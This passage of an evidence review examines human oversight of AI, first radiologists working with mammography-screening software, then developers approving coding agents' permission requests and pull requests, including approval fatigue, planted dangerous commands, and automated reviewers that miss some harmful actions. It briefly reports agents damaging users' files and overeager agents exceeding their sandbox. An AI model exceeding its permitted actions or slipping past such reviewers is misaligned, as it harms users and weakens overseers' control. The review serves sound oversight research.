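Programmes have tried four main ways of using software, and studies usually compare each with the arrangement it would change.

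| Design | Who reads each mammogram | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aid for one reader | One radiologist with software | One radiologist alone |
| Aid for two readers | Two radiologists, one or both with software | Two radiologists without software |
| Replacement | One radiologist and the software, with people arbitrating | Two radiologists |
| Allocation | One or two radiologists, depending on the software's score | Two radiologists |

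### Why the older software got two verdicts

American hospitals took up detection software quickly after regulators cleared it in the late 1990s. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 American centres, seven of which introduced the software during the study. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) found no benefit in a later, larger set of mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

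In a comment on a newsletter by the cardiologist Eric Topol, a researcher on the 2007 study recalled that early tests with volunteer readers had suggested the software made them more accurate. The improvement did not appear when radiologists used the software in ordinary practice.

In a British trial, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same kind of software. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* compared one reader using software with two readers using none. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, but the single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

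These results are compatible. Suppose one radiologist finds 85 of every 100 cancers, and adding either the software or a colleague raises this to 87. An American hospital with one reader would find two more cancers by adding the software, but might decide that they don't justify the extra false alarms. A British hospital with two readers could use the software in place of one of them and miss almost no more cancers than before. Gilbert and colleagues' comparison did not test one reader working alone, so the similar results could mean that the software helped a good deal or that the second reader had been adding little.

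Newer software raises far fewer false alarms. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 false marks per healthy woman with the AI they tested, whereas an earlier British study of older software counted 1.59 per case. The American results therefore predict poorly how current software will perform, but they are still a good reason not to rely on reader tests done outside normal practice.

### Adding an aid to one reader or two

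Current software has done better than older software in the American design. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea's single-reading programme. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's support and 5.01 without it. Recalls did not change significantly, so the extra cancers probably did not come just from recalling more women.

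The largest study of an aid added to two readers is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram. A case counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used the AI, and in most of that group only one did.

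The software tagged slightly more than half of the mammograms, the least suspicious ones, as normal. It also had what its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women at similar rates in the two groups, 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI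 group, so the alerts could account for most of the increase.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to account for this selection. Several other methods gave similar results, but no method can fully replace random assignment. The authors' affiliations include Vara, which makes the software.

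PRAIM allows a rough check of whether the normal tags made radiologists careless. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the other group (2.3 per 10,000). But radiologists in the AI group sent about the same share of these women to a consensus meeting (5.2% compared with 5.1%), which does not suggest that they read the images less carefully. The difference in cancers found could have other causes, because there were few cancers and the groups were self-selected. If it is real, about one more cancer was missed per 10,000 normal-tagged mammograms, compared with about ten more found per 10,000 women overall.

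More than half of the increase in cancer detection in PRAIM was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers the figures were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. To show that women benefit, the researchers will need to follow them for longer and count later cancers.

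#### A check after both readers have finished

A programme can also use AI only after two readers have decided whether to recall a woman. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested this on 10,889 women in Aberdeen in the GEMINI study. Routine double reading found 106 cancers. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these cases again and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

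Finding each extra cancer therefore took about 122 extra reviews and 5 extra recalls. Radiologists completed 63% of the reviews in under 30 seconds. The most common reason for not recalling a woman was that her earlier mammograms showed the same feature without notable change. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, so the AI led radiologists to reconsider some women whose mammograms their colleagues had already examined closely.

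In this design, the AI's opinion on a case cannot influence the first two readers, though they knew that the study was going on and that an AI would check their work. The design also adds to the workload. To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated combining it with a second change, in which the AI would replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman should not be recalled. This would have cut readings by up to 31% and still found the 11 extra cancers. The simulation assumed that the first reader would read just as well without a human colleague as backup. Some of the paper's authors worked for the companies behind the software, although the analysis took place in a separate secure system.

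### Replacing the second reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that compared several combinations of readers on the same women. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of them flagged a woman, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall her, and they could see the AI's score and the area it had outlined.

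The researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of first readers would have brought to the meeting and on to a diagnosis.

| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Only the AI flagged 19 of the 269 cancers, and only the second radiologist flagged 8. Replacing that radiologist with the AI would therefore miss those 8 but find 11 more cancers overall. Keeping everyone finds all 269, but the hospital loses the reading time it had hoped to save. This real screening programme shows the advantage, described earlier in theory, of a checker who fails on different cases.

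Each radiologist in the study knew that a colleague was reading the same mammograms, so the study could not show whether she would have worked differently with the AI as her only partner. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the hospital went on to replace one radiologist with the AI in 2023, and Dembrower told a conference that cancer detection had risen and recalls had fallen. These results are encouraging, but other changes between the two periods may have contributed to them.

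#### How much reading time a replacement saves

Replacing one reader halves the first readings but usually increases arbitration. If an arbitration takes k times as long as a single reading, and the share of women who need one rises from a₀ to a₁, the saving per woman is

1 − k(a₁ − a₀) readings

At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of cases sent to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% when Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI. An arbitration would have to take about 18 times as long as a reading to cancel the time saved. If it takes five times as long (k = 5), as Warren and colleagues assumed, the centre saves about 0.72 readings per woman out of 2.2, or 33%. They report a saving of 40% for the two centres together, but their counts give about 34% on that assumption. Kelly and colleagues found a saving of 32% for five services with the same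 rule. A service might save less money than time, because some services let radiographers do first readings but not arbitrations.

The software also needs a decision threshold that suits the place and the year. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently alongside normal screening at two services in 2023, using thresholds based on data from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers tightened the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, all the extra flags would have gone to arbitration, adding work that a hospital comparing products only on published accuracy would not have expected.

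### Software that decides who gets two readers

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the strongest evidence for any of these designs because it assigned women at random, 53,043 to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues' review, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks visible only on those that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

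An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have done harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results, which therefore concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

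There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, which the researchers defined as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI narrowly met that standard. But the trial does not establish that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, as the cancer news site Ecancer reported.

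Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity looks like better evidence than the interval cancers, but much of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here means

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and about 262 and 93 in the other group. If the interval cancer rate had been the same in both groups, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

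If all of the 76 or so extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about the same number, but they fell by 11. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval is a fall of 0.70 per 1,000, or about 37 cancers, according to figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Many of the extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening round would have found, or that would never have caused symptoms. Early detection helps women with the first kind but can harm women with the second through needless treatment. It is a hopeful sign that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), though the researchers present these counts only as description.

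The workload result is much more certain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% fall in screen reading, which is equivalent to using two readers for about 12% of women and one for the rest.

MASAI tested these changes together. Radiologists knew the scores, saw marks on the more suspicious mammograms, and kept double reading for the women most likely to have cancer. The trial did not test what would happen if a hospital used the same software and dropped the second reader for every woman. It also cannot show which change mattered most. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, or the scores may have made them look harder at the few mammograms that needed it. Low scores might also have led lone readers to read less carefully, with the benefits elsewhere outweighing the loss.

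The benefit also depends on the setting. According to the same comment on Topol's newsletter, Swedish screening has double reading and very low recall rates, while American radiologists usually read alone, recall more healthy women and often use three-dimensional images. Half of MASAI's appeal is that it saves second readings, which American hospitals usually don't do.

### When people overrule the AI

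Most of the studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review were simulations on old mammograms. Overall, they suggested that replacing a reader with AI left cancer detection about the same (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). Simulations rely on assumptions about how people would have used the AI's opinion, and recent studies show that people treat it differently from a colleague's.

According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists at the consensus meeting in ScreenTrustCAD recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI. For every 1,000 women flagged, this amounts to 142 recalls and about 5 cancers for a single radiologist, and 46 recalls and about 10 cancers for the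 AI.

The 22% is an average for the women who worried the radiologists most. The next woman they would have recalled might have had a much lower chance of cancer, so this does not mean they should have recalled more of the AI's cases. The women they did not recall had no further tests, so researchers need to know what happened to those women later to find out whether the radiologists were too dismissive.

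#### The NHS arbitration study

Warren and colleagues used mammograms old enough to have more than three years of follow-up. They selected 50,000 women from two London centres and analysed 45,602. The original first and second readers' decisions formed the human arm. In the AI arm, Google's software replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases from both arms under each centre's normal rules. They could see the AI's boxes on the images, so they knew when they were judging the AI's output.

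The study counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including 371 that the original screening had missed. The table shows approximate numbers calculated from the published percentages.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening, flagged before arbitration (of 352) | 352 | 349 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 326 | 325 |
| Later cancers flagged before arbitration (of 371) | 51 | 124 |
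| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
| Healthy women flagged before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had detected 73 more of the later cancers than the human arm, but after arbitration the difference was 10. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. The AI arm therefore met the study's standard for being no worse, but it was not a significant improvement. Both figures are low because the later cancers count as misses. Kelly and colleagues had tested the same software without arbitration and calculated that replacing a reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7%.

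In arbitration, the pairs correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags on healthy women. They also overruled 93 flags on women who had cancer. The original readers had missed 80 of those cancers too.

Those 93 women with cancer accounted for 3.9% of the roughly 2,400 AI flags that the pairs turned away. Among the women recalled after arbitration in the AI arm, 20% had cancer. The readers therefore sorted the AI's flags well, though not perfectly. Researchers knew the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. A pair who found nothing in the marked area would have been right about that area.

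In 24 of the 84 cases, though, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and marked nothing else. Some of these were probably real missed chances to detect cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have been reassured by earlier mammograms that looked the same, which the AI did not take into account, or may not have been able to see why the AI had marked the area. In other cases, extra marks may have made readers less willing to accept the correct one, since the cancers on which they overruled the AI had nearly three times as many false marks as those on which they accepted its marks. In a later survey, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

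The study's design favours the human arm, which starts with all 352 cancers found at the original screening because human readers caught them. The readers also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Several authors worked for Google, which could bias the study in the other direction. The main lesson for anyone planning to replace a reader still holds. If the AI's strength is finding subtle cancers, and people must approve each one, the programme will find only those that people can be convinced are real.

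### When the AI reads first

Arbitrators deal only with difficult cases, but in another arrangement the AI reads every mammogram first and a radiologist then reviews all of its decisions. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in Strasbourg in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each read the mammograms first. Four other radiologists, acting as second readers, then reviewed them with the first reader's marks visible and made the final decision. The researchers randomly varied whether the marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader was told which.

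| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

(The study's abstract gives 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8% as the AI's own results. Its results section shows that these are the figures after the second reader's review.)

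The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. Second readers removed many of these, so accuracy rose by almost 7 points after an AI first read and hardly at all after a human one. Enough false alarms remained that final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first.

The researchers then compared second readers' decisions after AI and human first opinions, adjusting for whether the first opinion was correct. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI (an odds ratio of 2.14, or 2.05 in the abstract). Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists scrutinise a machine more closely than a colleague. Another possible explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, which the analysis did not adjust for. Second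 readers rejected 63% of its false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over harmless masses, and a human first reader would seldom have flagged the deposits.

A fairer test compares second readers who were told the marks were the AI's with those who were not, since both groups faced the same software. Those who knew corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% for those who did not. This fits the idea that people look harder at work they know a machine has done. In the experiments described earlier, by contrast, wrong AI ratings led radiologists away from the right answer. Those radiologists were still forming their own judgement when they saw the AI's ratings, whereas the Strasbourg readers were explicitly asked to accept or reject existing marks. The Strasbourg readers had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

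Scepticism towards the AI also lowered sensitivity. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, whereas no second reader dismissed one that a human colleague had marked. About 184 readings in the AI-first group involved a breast with cancer, so the 13 dismissals lowered final sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. Without them it would have been roughly 92%, slightly higher than after a human first read. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, and in some cases the AI had also put a false mark on the other breast.

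The experiment is a poor guide to how many women a real programme would recall. Two in five of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Adjusted to a normal screening population, the recall rates would be 20.8% after an AI first read and 16.8% after a human one, several times the rate in British screening. A stricter threshold for the AI would probably have narrowed the gap in accuracy. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the software, although the main result did not favour its product.

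In this experiment, telling second readers that the marks came from an AI helped them catch its mistakes and did not clearly make them dismiss more of the cancers it had found. Seven of the 13 dismissals happened when readers knew and six when they did not. With so few dismissals, it is still possible that disclosure makes readers dismiss more cancers.

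## People who approve the work of AI agents

Someone who approves the work of an AI agent often sees only the end of a long job, whereas a radiologist who overrules an AI's mark on a mammogram has the whole image in front of her. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands and editing files. Suppose a developer asks one to make a shop's billing software handle refunds. The agent reads the code, plans the change, edits six files, runs some tests and reports that it has finished.

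People can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, it may stop and ask the developer for permission to run a command, such as one that deletes a folder. After it finishes, a colleague may review the result as a pull request, a proposed change that developers discuss before merging it into the shared code.

Both checks are harder than judging a single recommendation. The reviewer did not follow the work, so she has to work out why the agent changed each file. The agent writes code faster than she can read it. Its work looks finished and comes with a fluent explanation even when it is wrong, whereas a colleague's weak code often has loose ends that make a reviewer suspicious. Permission requests can arrive dozens of times a day, and nearly all of them are harmless.

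### Programmers who missed hidden errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the last two, it contained a hidden error that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

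They fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
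| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could have found this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed it. Most participants who missed an error had done some extra checking but had not thought of a test like this, so a rule requiring one more check would have changed little.

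Visible activity was also a poor indicator of careful work. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden error, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. The tasks where they fixed the error also took them nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though they spent some of the extra time on the repair.

After participants had completed three tasks and seen how their solutions had done, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks exposed the error more often and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Participants had also learned that the tasks could contain traps, which a developer at work has less reason to assume.

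Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that a visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors immediately after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

The experiment shows that a person's approval can be a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that the agent made people careless, because no group looked for the same errors in code they thought a person had written. Success depended heavily on the error, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating work may not teach people how to check it.

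### How developers supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. The developers supervised the agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Some found agent-written code so hard to review that they treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described the same shortcut, which misses hidden errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

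Users seem to scrutinize plans more than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easy to change and easier to read than finished code. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a count of errors caught.

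### Permission requests that keep coming

Approving 97% of permission requests is not by itself evidence of complacency. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, described below, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom cannot explain that rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

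To find out whether people read an AI agent's permission requests, researchers have to plant some that deserve refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the command did no harm. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

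This is direct evidence that people approve requests they should refuse, and the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. If the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who approved fastest, that could also explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so outsiders have a reason to repeat the study.

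Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). These counts cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because the reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

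#### What changes with experience

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had shifted from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

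That is plausible, and it would not be complacency if they noticed the problems that mattered, but the interruption rate does not measure whether they did. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who have turned off permission requests must also interrupt to stop actions they could previously have refused. People who distrust the agent may give up before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remain.

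### When code arrives faster than people can review it

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

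| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

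People were still reviewing pull requests. If the earlier shares in the table cover the same period as the earlier volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, because both the volume and the unreviewed share grew.

Reviewers also did not give AI-written code lighter treatment than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to get a human review. This pattern fits a shortage of reviewing time better than misplaced trust in AI, though both may have contributed.

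#### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite the thinner reviewing, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if human review had been catching many serious errors and nothing had replaced it.

The merge rate says little about this, because a less demanding reviewer merges more. The revert rate is more informative, but it depends on three things:

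revert rate = e × (1 − c) × n

Here e is the share of proposed changes that contain a serious error, c is the share of those errors that review catches, and n is the share of the remaining errors that someone later notices and undoes. Suppose e is 5%, c is 60% and n is 50%. Then 2% of all proposed changes add an error to the shared code, and developers later revert half of these, or 1% of all proposed changes. If review catches only 30% of errors, 3.5% of proposed changes add an error, and the revert rate should rise to 1.75%.

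The revert rate would stay at 1% if the agents' error rate, e, fell to about 2.9%, which would be good news. It would also stay at 1% if people noticed and undid only 29% of the surviving errors, perhaps because fewer of them understood the code. In that case, surviving errors would be 1.75 times as common per change, and with twice as many changes there would be 3.5 times as many of them. The rate could also be flat because automated review now catches the errors people used to catch, or because human review never caught many errors of this kind.

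Developers may also repair a faulty change without reverting it, so He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for one project) than to open a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses repairs by other people and errors that take months to surface. The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't establish that reviewers were catching as many errors as before.

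### Do reviewers relax as they get used to agents?

The company's figures do not show whether individual reviewers became less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined this in public code repositories, using 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months.

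Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as well as approving more. But people usually comment to ask for changes, so more approvals would by themselves mean fewer comments. In the extreme case where approvals never carry a comment, the other reviews would have averaged 1.4 comments at the start. If that average had stayed the same, the rise in approvals alone would have cut the overall average to 0.81, almost exactly what happened. The agents were also updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of their code, so the reviewers may have relaxed or may have responded sensibly to better work.

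Other studies of public repositories give mixed evidence on how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although developers merged them faster. More comments can result from careful reading or from worse code.

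*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests one reason for such disagreements. In a dataset of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, the share with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted code. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may have produced it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of code, including code with no trace of AI. Reviewers could have been paying less attention in general, or the changes could have become longer.

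### Adding tests, a second model or a senior engineer

Organisations often add another check before or after the person who approves, most commonly automated tests. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* took passing tests as proof that the work was correct, but the experiment had no group without tests, so it cannot show whether people would have checked more carefully without them. Tests are still worth having, since participants readily spotted the errors that made tests fail.

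A second model can take over most of the approving. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OpenAI. The coding agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so only 3 requests reached a person instead of 720.

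This could make human attention more useful, because someone who gets three doubtful requests has more reason to read them than someone who gets 720 mostly routine ones. But the person who gets three never sees the 713 that the reviewing agent approved. In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, so it would miss some harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

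Anthropic's planted commands give a rough estimate of how much a person would add to such a system. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers, who did not see its verdicts, blocked 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (90%). The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the rest, so their errors and the check's were somewhat correlated. The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

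The person can also become the fallback. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, and must judge requests from an agent that has already had several actions blocked. The analogy with drivers suggests that people will do this badly, but Anthropic has given no figures on how well users make these decisions.

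The argument that an AI's review makes the next human reviewer less careful also rests largely on an analogy with inspectors who could see a colleague's marks. He and colleagues showed that automated review spread as human review declined, but not that anyone read a change less closely because an AI had already approved it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) provides a little indirect evidence against automatic acceptance. Human-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate 4.2% higher than those without a Copilot review, while bot-written pull requests with such a review merged at a rate 21.5% lower. Developers evidently did not approve the bots' code automatically, but the speed of merging does not show how closely they read it.

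Some firms have a more experienced person approve the work as well. The Straits Times reported that Amazon has required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Advanced programmers got better results in *Looks Fine to Me*, which gives some support to this choice. But each engineer may leave some of the checking to the other, as people did in some of the double-checking experiments. None of the studies of AI agents measured whether this happens when two people approve AI-written code.

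The senior engineer also needs enough time. Suppose she approves the work of five colleagues and spends 20 minutes reviewing each pull request. At the earlier rate in He and colleagues' company, she would receive about five a day and need a little under two hours to review them. At the later rate, she would receive eleven and need almost four hours. If she still has only two hours, she must either let the queue grow or read each change in about half the time.

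## Changing what the reviewer sees, and when

An organisation that can't give the senior engineer more time can change what she sees and when. It can have her form her own view before the AI's advice appears, add an explanation or a confidence score to the advice, or put an extra step between the advice and her approval. These measures should lead her to reject more wrong advice, but may also lead her to reject correct advice.

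### When a measure stops paying

Suppose people accept 40% of an aid's wrong advice and 90% of its right advice, and an extra step lowers these figures to 25% and 82%. The step looks like a success, because acceptance fell by 15 points for wrong advice and only 8 for right advice. But most aids give far more right advice than wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting right advice always leads to an error and rejecting wrong advice always avoids one. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the step pays only when

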